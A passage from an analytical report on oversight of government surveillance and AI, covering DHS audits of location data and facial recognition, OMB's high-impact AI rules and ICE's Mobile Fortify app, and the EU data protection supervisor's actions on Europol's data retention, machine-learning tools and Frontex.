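In 2023 the inspector general published two audits of how DHS agencies locate phones. One covered commercial telemetry data, the location histories that phone apps collect and companies sell. CBP, ICE and the Secret Service bought and used this data without the approved privacy impact assessment that federal law requires before purchase, the trade publication HSToday reported. Some staff shared passwords, supervisors did not review the searches, and one employee used the data to track coworkers.

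The assessment was the department's own form of prior approval, and it failed because nobody enforced it. According to Biometric Update's *DHS quietly built pathway to track Americans through advertising data economy*, the auditors blamed weak internal controls and too little oversight by the privacy office.

One of the inspector general's eight recommendations was that ICE stop using the data until it had approved assessments. ICE refused, arguing that the data produced leads investigators would otherwise miss, and the federal tracker lists the recommendation as open. CBP stopped collecting new data and wrote an assessment in 2024, and the tracker lists its recommendation as closed. But CBP kept using the data it had already bought, as AI Analytics' *CBP’s retrospective commercial telemetry assessment* (2026) notes. An assessment written after the purchase can restrict later use, but it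 can't make the agency think before buying, which was the law's purpose.

The broadest recommendation, for a single department-wide policy on location data, was still open on 9 September 2026, nearly three years after the audit, according to AI Analytics' *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* (2026). Members of Congress have meanwhile asked for a second investigation, citing press reports that ICE had bought another location product, Webloc.

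The other 2023 audit, *Secret Service and ICE Did Not Always Adhere to Statute and Policies*, examined cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect and reveal their location. In the cases the auditors reviewed, Secret Service and ICE agents had obtained the search warrants they needed. But they did not always follow federal law and department policy in emergencies, and ICE had also broken privacy rules, according to HSToday's summary. Judges' review of each use worked better here than the department's own oversight of the technology. The report made six recommendations, and the inspector general marked it as law enforcement sensitive.

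### Reviews of facial recognition and AI

In 2021 the GAO found a more basic problem with facial recognition, which was that thirteen federal agencies were not keeping track of which outside face-matching systems their employees used. The GAO made two recommendations to each agency. Twelve agencies accepted both, while the Postal Service accepted one and part of the other (GAO 2021). The firearms agency ATF has still only partly carried out the first recommendation.

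A second review, GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), covered seven law enforcement agencies in the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. They had used four commercial or nonprofit services that compare a picture with a large collection of photographs, sometimes billions. All seven agencies began without requiring any training, and six ran about 60,000 searches while they had no such requirement. At the FBI, 196 people had used one of the services, and ten had completed training in facial recognition.

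The agencies accepted all ten recommendations and have carried out seven.

| Agency | What the GAO recommended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | Check regularly that users have completed training | Done in June 2024, with a yearly review of accounts |
| FBI | Require training, and make the requirement clear to its ethics and privacy staff (two recommendations) | Done, through a policy of December 2023 |
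| CBP | Find out how much staff use the services, and whether training would help (two recommendations) | Done; CBP let both services lapse and introduced a training course |
| Justice Department | Plan the release of a policy that protects civil rights | Done, through an interim policy of December 2023 |
| Justice Department | Meet outstanding privacy requirements, and evaluate how its agencies follow the privacy process (two recommendations) | Open in January 2026, with no date for completion |
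| DHS | Evaluate how its agencies follow the privacy process | Done in April 2024 |
| DHS | Meet outstanding privacy requirements | Open; officials said in June 2025 that they were working on it |

This is a better record than the Dutch police had with their hacking inspectors. The GAO's review did constrain CBP, which gave up two tools after the GAO asked who was using them. But the completed recommendations mostly produced training and policies, and the three still open all concern privacy requirements, which the agencies had also neglected with the phone data. The GAO also examined services that the agencies were already using in 2022. The department evaluated its privacy process in 2024, but the same problem arose with a new tool a year later.

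Auditors have also examined the department's AI more broadly. The GAO recommended that DHS check the accuracy of its public AI inventory, one of eight recommendations that the department accepted (GAO). In a report released in early 2025, the inspector general praised DHS for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but listed 20 things it needed to improve, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). HSToday's *DHS Advances AI Governance but Gaps in Oversight and Compliance Remain* adds that the department had not fully carried out its own AI strategy. Both audits dealt with how the department manages AI in general, so a border officer could not have used either one to judge whether a particular face match was reliable.

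### The White House rule for high-impact AI

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum with rules for federal agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and its main purpose is to speed up the use of AI. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, argued that agencies had fallen behind largely because of unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing (White House, 2025). The new memorandum still kept compulsory safeguards for what it calls high-impact AI.

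A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, for example, people's rights, privacy or safety. OMB presumes that many police and border uses qualify, including identifying suspects, matching faces or fingerprints in law enforcement, searching for faces in public places, and scoring the risk that foreign nationals pose when they apply for visas or asylum. Human review of the output does not by itself exempt a system.

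Agencies must apply seven practices to high-impact AI:

1. test it before deployment in conditions that reflect the real world
2. complete an impact assessment before deployment
3. monitor it for falling performance and harm to people's rights
4. train the staff who operate it
5. provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
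7. collect feedback from users and the public

The impact assessment must explain the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system must review it, and a named official must then sign to accept the risk. This is stricter than internal control under the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require a separate reviewer. But the reviewer works for the agency that wants the system, and the agency needs no outside approval. If the vendor withholds its source code and data, the agency may test the product by querying it, or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results.

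OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. They had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. Intelligence agencies are exempt from these requirements, and the memorandum excludes national security systems entirely.

An agency has several ways to keep a system running without meeting the requirements. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after deciding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and normally publish a summary of the reasons. Only the chief AI officer can make this decision, so it is clear who is responsible, but the same officer also has the job of promoting AI in the agency. Under the EU Act, the authority that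 can let police use an uncertified system in an emergency is meant to be independent of the police.

The chief AI officer can also certify a use as a pilot. Pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt from the seven practices, though agencies must still follow them where practicable. An official can also decide that a system on OMB's list isn't high-impact, but must notify the chief AI officer in writing.

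DHS has relied heavily on the last of these options. In its January 2026 inventory, it classed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not high-impact". Many of the 46 belonged to CBP and ICE. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that ELITE produces only address data, which are not a principal basis for decisions. But addresses largely determine whose homes officers visit, even though they may well be a minor factor in deciding whether to deport someone.

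### Mobile Fortify

Immigration officers use the Mobile Fortify app to scan faces and fingerprints in the street and to photograph identity documents. The app sends the pictures to CBP, whose matching software compares them with government records and returns possible matches with names and other details. ICE officers see the results, but ICE does not own the software and did not train, test or evaluate it, according to its entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025). The supplier is NEC, whose face-matching software British police also use.

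CBP had previously matched faces mainly at ports of entry. ICE emailed its officers telling them to use the facial recognition app on people whose identity they did not know, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The department describes the app as a faster way to confirm someone's identity when officers have little information, and mentions both finding victims and enforcing immigration law as uses.

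In February 2025, before the app went into use, the department drew up a privacy threshold analysis, a short form for deciding whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. The form recorded that Mobile Fortify did need one. But the privacy officers of CBP and ICE decided that existing assessments of other systems were sufficient, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a campaign group that led a coalition letter against the app. One of those assessments covered the Enforcement Integrated Database, in which ICE keeps its records.

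Agencies can sensibly reuse an assessment when a new tool handles the same data in the same way, but it is hard to argue that this tool does. An assessment of a database of people whom officers have already dealt with is little help in judging the risk to a passer-by whose face an officer scans by mistake. EPIC also reports, citing the threshold analysis, that people can't opt out of a scan and that the department keeps the data, including that of US citizens, for 15 years.

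ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, nearly seven weeks after OMB issued its memorandum. The department's January 2026 inventory contained the following answers.

| Safeguard | ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | In progress |
| Impact assessment | In progress; potential impacts to follow |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring for harm | Protocols in development |
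| Training of operators | In progress |
| Fail-safe | In progress |
| Appeal process | In progress |
| Feedback from users | In progress |

OMB required testing and an impact assessment before deployment, and Mobile Fortify was a new system. ICE could argue that it had until April 2026 to comply, which is a fair reading of the deadline for documenting the practices. The extra year also made sense for systems that were already running in April 2025. But if it covers new systems too, an agency can launch them without the testing and assessment that OMB required beforehand.

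CBP reported that it had sufficient monitoring protocols for the app, while ICE was still developing its own, according to a Wired report quoted in Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says*. Both accounts could be right, since CBP runs the matching software and ICE officers use the app on their phones. But this arrangement leaves a gap in monitoring, because CBP can track how the algorithm scores faces but is less likely to notice what officers do with a wrong match.

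### After the April deadline

The department updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. By then it had filled in most of the missing information for its high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, asked what had happened between April and July with the systems whose safeguards the department had not yet documented. Under the memorandum, the department should have stopped using any that did not comply.

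Some entries became less informative. CBP decided that its app for travellers to confirm their identity was no longer high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted its entries on the app's safeguards. ICE moved a tool for reading and analysing number plates back to the pilot stage, although it had been in operation since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". Pilot status exempted the tool from the seven practices if its use was small and temporary.

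ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One had screened job applicants' CVs since January. The other, the Hurricane Score, had rated people since 2019 from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. These retirements may be the best evidence that the rule constrains anyone, because an agency may drop a scoring tool rather than justify it. But ICE gave no reason, and Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not been much help.

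One advantage of the inventory over anything in Europe's plans for police AI is that anybody can read it. Outsiders noticed the deletions because they could compare the January and July versions. They would not be able to see a similar change in the EU's non-public register of police and border systems.

In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE might give more than a thousand other agencies a face-scanning app for checking immigration status. Some local police already had access, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). OMB's memorandum binds federal agencies but not local police, so it is unclear who would have to train a sheriff's deputy or hear an appeal from someone the deputy had wrongly identified.

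### What the inspector general can still see

On 4 February 2026 Cuffari's office announced an audit of how the department collects, shares and secures biometric and other personal data in immigration enforcement. A week earlier, two senators had asked for an audit of the department's surveillance purchases, and Cuffari (2026) told them his audit would address a number of their questions. The audit began more than eight months after officers started using Mobile Fortify. His office would not promise a completion date and said that access to information is one of the things that affect how long a review takes (DHS OIG, 2026).

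Cuffari's staff already had serious trouble getting access. His March letter listed eleven cases in which the department had denied them records or entry to secret programmes. They had been able to search the Enforcement Integrated Database for about ten years, until ICE ended that access on 19 November 2025 at CBP's request. CBP and ICE had relied on the same database's privacy assessment for Mobile Fortify. An auditor checking whether officers had detained people after a wrong match would probably need those records.

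CBP would provide only predefined extracts from its portal on arrests, detentions and releases, and TSA, the airport security agency, did the same with its passenger screening data. Cuffari objected that his staff could not check whether the extracts were complete. MI5's inspectors had a similar difficulty when they relied on the service's own description of its systems.

The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied that the inspector general had to justify his requests under a framework of six variables, and accused him of wanting unlimited, real-time access to every system. Kristi Noem, the secretary at the time, denied blocking his investigations and said that he only needed to give details of what he wanted. Some limits on access are reasonable for databases that hold information on millions of people, and European law restricts regulators to the data they need, but Congress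 gave inspectors general broader access. Cuffari denied asking for unlimited access. He pointed out that Percival cited no act of Congress limiting his access, and that Noem had not invoked her special power, which would have required her to explain herself in writing.

However, Noem had asked him for a list of all his open work, including criminal investigations, so she could consider whether to end any of it. An auditor who knows this may choose safer subjects, and outsiders would not be able to tell.

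### Dismissals and cuts since January 2025

In late January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general at once. The White House cited changing priorities. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. In September 2025 federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals broke the law. She did not reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued, because the president could have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

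The ruling shows that the notice rule gives inspectors general little protection. It can slow a dismissal and force the president to explain it, but Congress never limited the acceptable reasons. The administration also makes a broader constitutional argument that an elected president must be able to remove officials who use executive power, including inspectors general, because they work in the executive branch. On that theory, inspectors general can help the president control the departments, but Congress can't make them independent of him.

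Cuffari kept his job. Trump had nominated him in his first term, and an official inquiry in 2024 had found that he gave Congress incorrect or misleading information. This history made him an unlikely person to accuse the department of systematic obstruction, so his accusation is more credible. His staff could not get the data even though nobody had dismissed him, which suggests that an inspector general's independence and his access can fail separately. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages elsewhere, as well as the dismissals.

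In March 2025 the department cut nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and of two ombudsman offices that dealt with immigration cases and detention. A spokeswoman said these offices had obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would continue to perform the offices' legal duties. The cuts came two months before ICE launched Mobile Fortify, when an internal civil rights adviser would have had the best chance to ask for a test or an appeal process.

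The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a separate body of up to five members that reviews federal counter-terrorism programmes. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump dismissed its three Democratic members and left it with one. Without a quorum, the board can't open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. The administration argued that the president could dismiss members at will because the law creating the board does not expressly protect them. A district judge ruled for two of the dismissed members in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July while it considered the case.

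The GAO was better placed than the others because only Congress can remove its head, and it kept reporting on the department. In a July 2026 letter to Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, it said that DHS had carried out 86 per cent of the recommendations it made five years earlier, and that 507 recommendations were still open. That rate is respectable, but five years is a long time for a tool like Mobile Fortify, which was in use within weeks of the rule that should have delayed it.

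## The EU data protection supervisor, Europol and Frontex

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) can give orders, whereas the American auditors can only recommend changes. It is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions and agencies, including Europol, which collects and analyses police data from the member states, and Frontex, the border agency. In January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to delete large sets of data on people with no established link to crime. Less than six months later, the EU's legislators changed the law so that Europol could keep the data.

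### Appointment, budget and powers

One person, the Supervisor, heads the EDPS. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, jointly appoint the Supervisor for five years, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss him. Wojciech Wiewiórowski has held the post since December 2019. His term ended two years ago, but the EDPS website still lists him because a Supervisor stays in office until a successor arrives. A Supervisor who wants a second term needs the support of Parliament and the Council, which also write the laws he enforces, and Wiewiórowski took both of them to court.

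The same two institutions decide the budget. In 2024 the EDPS had €24.3 million and 137 staff, according to the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), the yearly review of its spending. About €8.4 million of this went to the European Data Protection Board, the network of national regulators, whose secretariat the EDPS provides. The EDPS also rents its building from Parliament and relies on Parliament and the Commission for much of its IT, although it supervises both. Sharing services saves a small body money and doesn't give Parliament control over its decisions. But Parliament also used the review to tell the EDPS to work cooperatively with the other institutions "in order to avoid costly legal procedures", and complained that the EDPS's lawsuit cast doubt on its attitude to the legislators. It also called for adequate funding for the EDPS's work on AI.

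The EDPS may enter Europol's premises and see all the personal data it needs for an inquiry. It can admonish an agency, order it to delete data, or ban it from processing them. It has also used its powers against the European Commission, a more powerful body than Europol. In 2024 it ordered the Commission to stop sending data through its office software to Microsoft outside the European Economic Area. The Commission changed its arrangements, and the EDPS closed the case the following year.

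### How Europol's forensic network grew

The law allows Europol to process personal data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, victims, witnesses and informants (JURIST, *EU data supervisor orders Europol to erase data on individuals*, 2022). Staff therefore have to work out which category each person in a file belongs to. This is easy for a short police report but very slow for the contents of seized phones or the call records of a whole district.

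In *They protect the law while breaking it*, Fotiadis, Zandonini and colleagues used leaked emails, internal reports and interviews with former officials to reconstruct what happened to such files. Europol had set up its Computer Forensic Network in 2012 as a separate, secure place for data too large or too risky for its ordinary systems. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130 people, governments sent Europol huge quantities of data and expected quick results. Much of it went into the network, including the phone logs of people who had simply been near the Bataclan concert hall.

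By 2019 the network held at least two petabytes, almost 420 times as much as Europol's main database for other work. On 15 February that year, Europol's internal data protection officer, Daniel Drewer, warned three deputy directors that 99 per cent of the agency's data were in the network, without basic safeguards. He had time to check only some of Europol's projects, but for those alone the network contained nearly 25 million records, while the main system held 1.2 million. Many users also appeared to have administrator rights, which allow someone to change data and erase the record of the change. A security assessment listed 32 problems, nine of them severe, and concluded that Europol needed a new system.

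Drewer also warned that the EDPS might ban the processing, which could come "close to a complete shutdown of operational business at Europol". On 1 April, about six weeks after his report, Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, told the EDPS about the problem. Britain's MI5 had faced a similar threat to its warrants and waited much longer to tell its Commissioner. But by April the EDPS had been supervising Europol for almost two years and had not found the problem itself.

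### The admonishment and the order

The EDPS opened an inquiry in April 2019 and admonished Europol in September 2020 for continuing to store large volumes of data without sorting people into categories. The EDPS (2022) acknowledged that Europol had since taken some measures, but Europol had still not set a time limit for sorting the data and discarding the rest.

On 3 January 2022 the EDPS set the time limit itself, in an order it made public a week later. Europol had to categorise the people in each new dataset within six months or erase the data. It had a year to do the same for datasets it already held. The order didn't affect people whom Europol had already placed in a lawful category. Riehle (2022), in *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol*, notes that the size of the datasets was one of the main reasons Europol had not categorised them.

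Europol objected that the order would damage its ability to analyse large and complex datasets for national police forces. The EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, called the potential risk "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Their objection has some force, because Europol has to process some data on innocent people to find out that they are innocent. Analysts often cannot tell whether a phone number belongs to a courier or to the courier's dentist until they have compared it with other data. The order allowed such processing for a limited time, so the real disagreement was over how long that should be. Six months may have been too short for the largest investigations.

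### Legislators allow what the supervisor forbade

Parliament and the Council were already negotiating a revision of the Europol Regulation when the order arrived. France, which then chaired the Council, prepared a way to legalise the processing retroactively, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*. Member states considered the data crucial for fighting crime.

The amended regulation took effect in late June 2022. It normally gives Europol 18 months to categorise new data, and up to three years in justified cases. Transitional provisions let member states authorise Europol to continue processing large datasets that they had shared before the change, the same datasets that the EDPS had ordered Europol to delete. The EDPS (2022) warned that the new rules would make its order ineffective and strongly doubted that the retroactive authorisation was legal.

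Legislators may disagree with a regulator, and they did so openly, through an ordinary legislative procedure. They also gave Europol a legal deadline for sorting data, which it had lacked in 2019. The EDPS deserves some credit for this because its inquiry documented the problem. But the normal deadline is three times as long as the one the EDPS had ordered. For the old data, the change mainly ratified what Europol had already done, as Congress's exemption did for the Tellico Dam.

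The retroactive part is harder to defend. Parliament and the Council could have provided any longer deadlines that member states needed in future and still let the order stand for data that Europol had stored unlawfully. Some investigations would have lost material, but Europol would have learned that ignoring an admonishment had consequences.

### The case against Parliament and the Council

In September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the transitional provisions. Member states, Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any EU law in this way, but others generally have to show that the law directly concerns them. The General Court applied that requirement to the EDPS. On 6 September 2023 it dismissed the action as inadmissible because the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS's legal situation, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The action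 brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023).

eucrim's *General Court* gives three of the reasons. The new law didn't change the nature or scope of the EDPS's tasks, and it could go on using its powers. Its order was an administrative decision, which can't restrict what legislators write into a later law. Lastly, the provisions left Europol some discretion over how it analysed the data, so their effect was not purely automatic.

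The EDPS appealed, arguing among other things that it needed a remedy to protect its independence. The Court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona, agreed in May 2025 that the EDPS had shown how the provisions could affect its legal position. As Riehle (2025) summarises the opinion, the role of enforcing data protection should not be restricted without good reason, and the General Court should have examined the substance of the case. Such opinions are not binding, and on 17 November 2026 the Court of Justice ruled against the EDPS. According to Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, the judges' main point was that the EDPS is not a constitutional organ of the EU like Parliament or the Council.

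Henrik Alexandersson, who writes for the Swedish digital rights group Femte juli, thinks the ruling makes the EDPS meaningless (*EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, 2026). He objects that the Court looked at the Supervisor's formal powers, while the complaint was that legislators had cancelled an earlier decision in practice. That criticism is fair, but "meaningless" goes too far. The EDPS can still give orders under the current law, and the judges ruled only on who may bring the case, not on whether the retroactive authorisation is lawful or whether keeping the data is compatible with fundamental rights.

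Others could still raise those questions, such as people whose data Europol kept. But these people seldom know that Europol has their data, and the EDPS, which did know, can't bring the case for them.

### What the inspectors could see

The order concerned how long Europol kept data. The EDPS was also following up weaknesses in the forensic network, and made about 150 recommendations. In late 2023 the EDPS still could not always determine whether someone had looked at or altered particular personal data. An EDPS spokesperson told Fotiadis and colleagues that investigators could only "infer" this because the logs were so limited.

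In February 2026 the EDPS told the parliamentary group that monitors Europol that it was closing this work. Europol had carried out 135 of its 150 recommendations, a good rate compared with most inspectorates. The EDPS described the other 15 as "issues of particular importance", and they included core security safeguards. Europol is moving to a new forensic system, which may make some of them obsolete. Even so, the EDPS, which has the power to give orders, chose to stop monitoring while the logs and security were still deficient.

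Europol may also have had a system that the EDPS didn't know about. Its online counter-terrorism unit had an environment for collecting data from the internet, which staff called the "Pressure Cooker" and which the unit managed without the IT department. In October 2022 an employee warned senior officials by email that regulators might soon notice the "irregular situation". The EDPS told the journalists that nobody had mentioned the Pressure Cooker to it during its inquiry, and that it first saw the name in Europol's IT work plan for 2022.

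A former senior official told Fotiadis and colleagues that the inspections were "a polite conversation" rather than a raid by IT experts. If inspectors mostly look at what the agency presents to them, their legal right to see everything doesn't help them examine a system they don't know exists. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors in Britain had the same difficulty with MI5.

Europol says that it reported the forensic network voluntarily, that Pressure Cooker is just an internal name for an environment that operates lawfully, and that the claim that it hid systems misrepresents the facts. Much of the evidence against Europol comes from unnamed former officials, who may have old quarrels with the agency, but the evidence also includes the emails and the security assessment. The EDPS warned in February 2026 that the replacement for the Pressure Cooker could become a parallel version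 of Europol's regular systems.

Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on unlawful Europol processing of personal data* reports that three activists complained to the EDPS in July and asked it to ban unlawful processing. *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reports that by November the EDPS had opened a fact-finding investigation into the forensic network and the Pressure Cooker. The investigation began after journalists published accounts from former officials, and only months after the EDPS had stopped monitoring the network. The EDPS has not found any new violation so far.

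### Europol's machine-learning tools

Europol could also use its large datasets to train algorithms. In 2020 and 2021, police broke into three encrypted phone services that criminals used. Europol was meant to pass the messages between national authorities, but it kept copies, including more than 60 million messages from one of the services, EncroChat. *Hungry for data* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its partners, found that by late 2020 Europol planned to train seven models on the EncroChat data to flag suspicious conversations. Europol's rules didn't yet give it an explicit mandate to develop AI for investigations.

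Europol consulted the EDPS about the project and abandoned it in February 2021, after the EDPS indicated that it would want to monitor the work more closely. When ten inspectors visited Europol's headquarters that September, they found almost no documentation from the time when staff were developing the models. The documents Europol provided were all written after development had stopped, and they only partly reflected what the developers had done. Staff had also failed to consider the risk of bias in training and use, or the models' statistical accuracy. Europol's analysts thought there was little danger of a model implicating the wrong person, and nobody had used the models in a real investigation.

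The EDPS published its inspection findings in a December 2022 report, nearly two years after the project ended. By then the amended regulation had given Europol wide powers to develop and use AI. The inspection came too late to improve the models, but the earlier consultation had led Europol to drop the project when it faced closer supervision. Whether that was a good result depends on how useful the models would have been, which nobody tested.

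The documentation gap matters for certification because an AI Act certifier starts from the provider's technical file. A file written after the event can look complete and still leave out the choices that caused a fault. Inspectors noticed the problem here because they could compare the documents with what staff told them on site.

The EDPS has since had more influence on individual tools, as two later examples show.

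| Tool | What the EDPS warned about | What Europol did |
|---|---|---|
| EU-CARES, which since October 2023 has automatically checked child abuse reports from the United States against Europol's databases and passed them to member states | Wrong matches, and reports naming people whose stolen accounts someone else had used | Agreed to mark doubtful data as unconfirmed, add alerts for anomalies and remove withdrawn reports more reliably |
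| NeoFace Watch, face recognition software from NEC | Lower accuracy for children, and inconsistent results if the old and new systems ran side by side | Excluded children under 12 |

These changes are useful, but they don't show how often the tools are wrong. EU-CARES had processed more than 780,000 reports by February 2025, and Europol leaves it to the member states to judge whether a report is sound. Germany's federal police, which receives such reports directly from the same American source, told Solomon that 48 per cent of the 205,728 reports it received in 2024 had no investigative value. That figure shows how much unsuitable material can enter such a system, but it isn't an error rate, because a report can be useless without naming the wrong person.

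Europol supported its choice of face recognition software with two studies by the American standards agency NIST. One of them did not use pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras, the kinds Europol would search with. In a related evaluation, an NEC algorithm failed to identify up to 38 per cent of faces in poorly lit photographs. NEC replied that the software came first in NIST's latest round and had produced no false identifications in Britain's tests under typical live conditions. British police have reported false alerts from the same product, so NEC was presumably referring to a stricter threshold.

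Europol also has its own fundamental rights officer, whose opinions are not binding. The officer cleared NeoFace Watch in November 2024, a month after Europol signed the contract with NEC, but warned that false matches could harm the right to a fair trial. In an earlier assessment, the officer acknowledged that there were no tools for assessing AI against fundamental rights, and that the office had drawn on ethics guidelines, including a 1998 textbook on public administration.

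The EDPS will have more to examine. An internal Europol plan from 2023 lists 25 possible models, including ones that would detect deepfakes or work out where a photograph was taken. The parliamentary group that monitors Europol asked for a detailed report on the AI programme, but the agency sent four pages of general description.

### Frontex

Frontex officers interview people who have just crossed the border to gather information on smuggling and other cross-border crime. The EDPS's main finding on Frontex was that it automatically passed reports about suspects from these interviews to Europol. The law allowed Frontex to share such data only after determining, case by case, that Europol strictly needed it.

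EDPS auditors visited Frontex in October 2022 and published their report in May 2023. They doubted that the interviews were truly voluntary, because the people interviewed had just arrived and their freedom may be restricted. Frontex stopped the automatic transfers soon after the report, and the EDPS opened a formal investigation. It ended with the EDPS reprimanding Frontex for sending the data without the required assessment, a decision made public in January 2025. The EDPS saw no need for a ban because the transfers had already stopped.

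In 2022 it had also reprimanded Frontex for moving to cloud software without properly assessing the risks, and ordered it to redo the assessment.

In this case a critical audit achieved more than the binding order against Europol. Frontex could change a procedure for sharing data without giving up anything central to its work, whereas Europol would have lost data that its member states badly wanted. No government seems to have thought the Frontex transfers worth changing the law for. The EDPS also had a simpler task, because the transfers were a standing practice between two agencies it supervises, and it could examine both. But stopping the transfers did not undo the earlier ones, since Europol already had the data.

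### Three roles for the same agencies

In March 2026 Wiewiórowski described his office's new tasks to a parliamentary working group. *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026) lists the office's roles as market surveillance authority for AI in the EU institutions and notified body for certain biometric systems, alongside its existing role as data protection authority. The office must also comply with the Act when it uses AI. The table applies these roles to a face-matching system that Europol wants to buy.

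| Role | What the EDPS would do | Who in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Advise before use, inspect how Europol handles the data, and order changes or a ban | Data protection staff |
| Notified body | Grant or refuse the certificate, if the system needs one | AI Act unit |
| Market surveillance authority | Look for faults in use, receive complaints, and order correction or withdrawal | AI Act unit |
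| Fundamental rights body | Request documents about the system from the market surveillance authority | Data protection staff |

The EDPS has the last role because it put itself, as data protection authority, on the list of bodies that protect fundamental rights at EU level. The other two bodies on the list are the European Ombudsman and the authority for European political parties. An EDPS official who wanted the documents on a certified system would therefore be requesting them from colleagues in the same office.

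The EDPS set up its AI unit in October 2024 with two people from elsewhere in the office. According to the European Parliament's review, the 2025 budget covered two permanent posts and five contract staff. The EDPS told Parliament that this was too few to supervise AI in border control, migration, justice and law enforcement. Wiewiórowski said in March that the office had moved in staff from other units and recruited more, but did not say how many. Seven people could probably assess one or two biometric systems a year while monitoring the rest, but they could do little else, and few of them would be specialists in testing face recognition.

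At the end of 2024 the supervisor's office had 104 admissible data protection complaints open. The European Ombudsman found that it had taken six years to assess one complaint, which she considered maladministration. The AI unit will also have to handle complaints under the AI Act, and a person whom Europol has wrongly matched should not have to wait six years for an assessment.

Most of the preparation so far has been cooperative. The EDPS has created a network of AI contact people in the institutions and made study visits to Europol and Frontex. It also ran a voluntary survey through the contact people, in which potentially high-risk systems were most common in policing, borders and justice, and in staff management. Before the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, it asked the institutions to check their own systems for prohibited practices, and none reported any.

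This is a sensible way to begin, since the EDPS can't plan its inspections without knowing roughly which systems exist. But a voluntary survey depends on the agencies being candid, and a unit that kept an internet system from its own IT department is very unlikely to have listed it. The EDPS needs to check the answers against what its data protection inspectors find.

### What a separate unit solves

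Wiewiórowski told the working group that he had made the AI unit organisationally independent of the data protection staff. He was also considering new rules of procedure for cooperation between the two, including limits on which confidential information they could exchange.

Separating the AI unit from the data protection inspectors protects one kind of independence. If the AI unit certifies Europol's face-matching system and data protection inspectors later find that Europol searches photographs it should have deleted, the inspectors have no reason to defend the certificate, because they didn't grant it. They can also order Europol to stop the searches under data protection law, without using the AI Act. Few national certifiers can offer such a second opinion unless they also divide their staff.

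But the separation doesn't solve the self-review problem, because the AI unit both certifies systems and enforces the AI Act's rules on them afterwards. Even if the EDPS split the unit again, the same Supervisor would be responsible for both halves and would have to approve a public finding against his own office.

The EDPS has launched a pilot regulatory sandbox to help institutions test AI under its guidance. If Europol brought a biometric system to a full sandbox, the EDPS would advise on its development and could later have to certify it. The French intelligence commission accepts a similar dual role because it gives the commission early influence on algorithms. The EDPS could avoid combining the roles by excluding systems it may have to certify, or by assigning different people to each role, although the latter would be difficult with seven posts.

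Separating the EDPS's data protection staff too strictly from its AI unit would also do harm. The data protection staff know that Europol's logs were unreliable and that its documentation on the EncroChat models came late. A certifier needs this information to decide how far to trust Europol's technical file. The British regulator audited police face recognition without knowing what the Home Office's tests had found, and the EDPS could create the same problem internally. The EDPS's new rules would therefore do best to let findings about an agency pass freely to the AI unit and to separate the decision-makers instead.

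Nobody will be able to test the arrangement for some time. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, and when they do, the grace period for older systems will probably cover the face recognition that Europol already uses.

### Europol's next mandate

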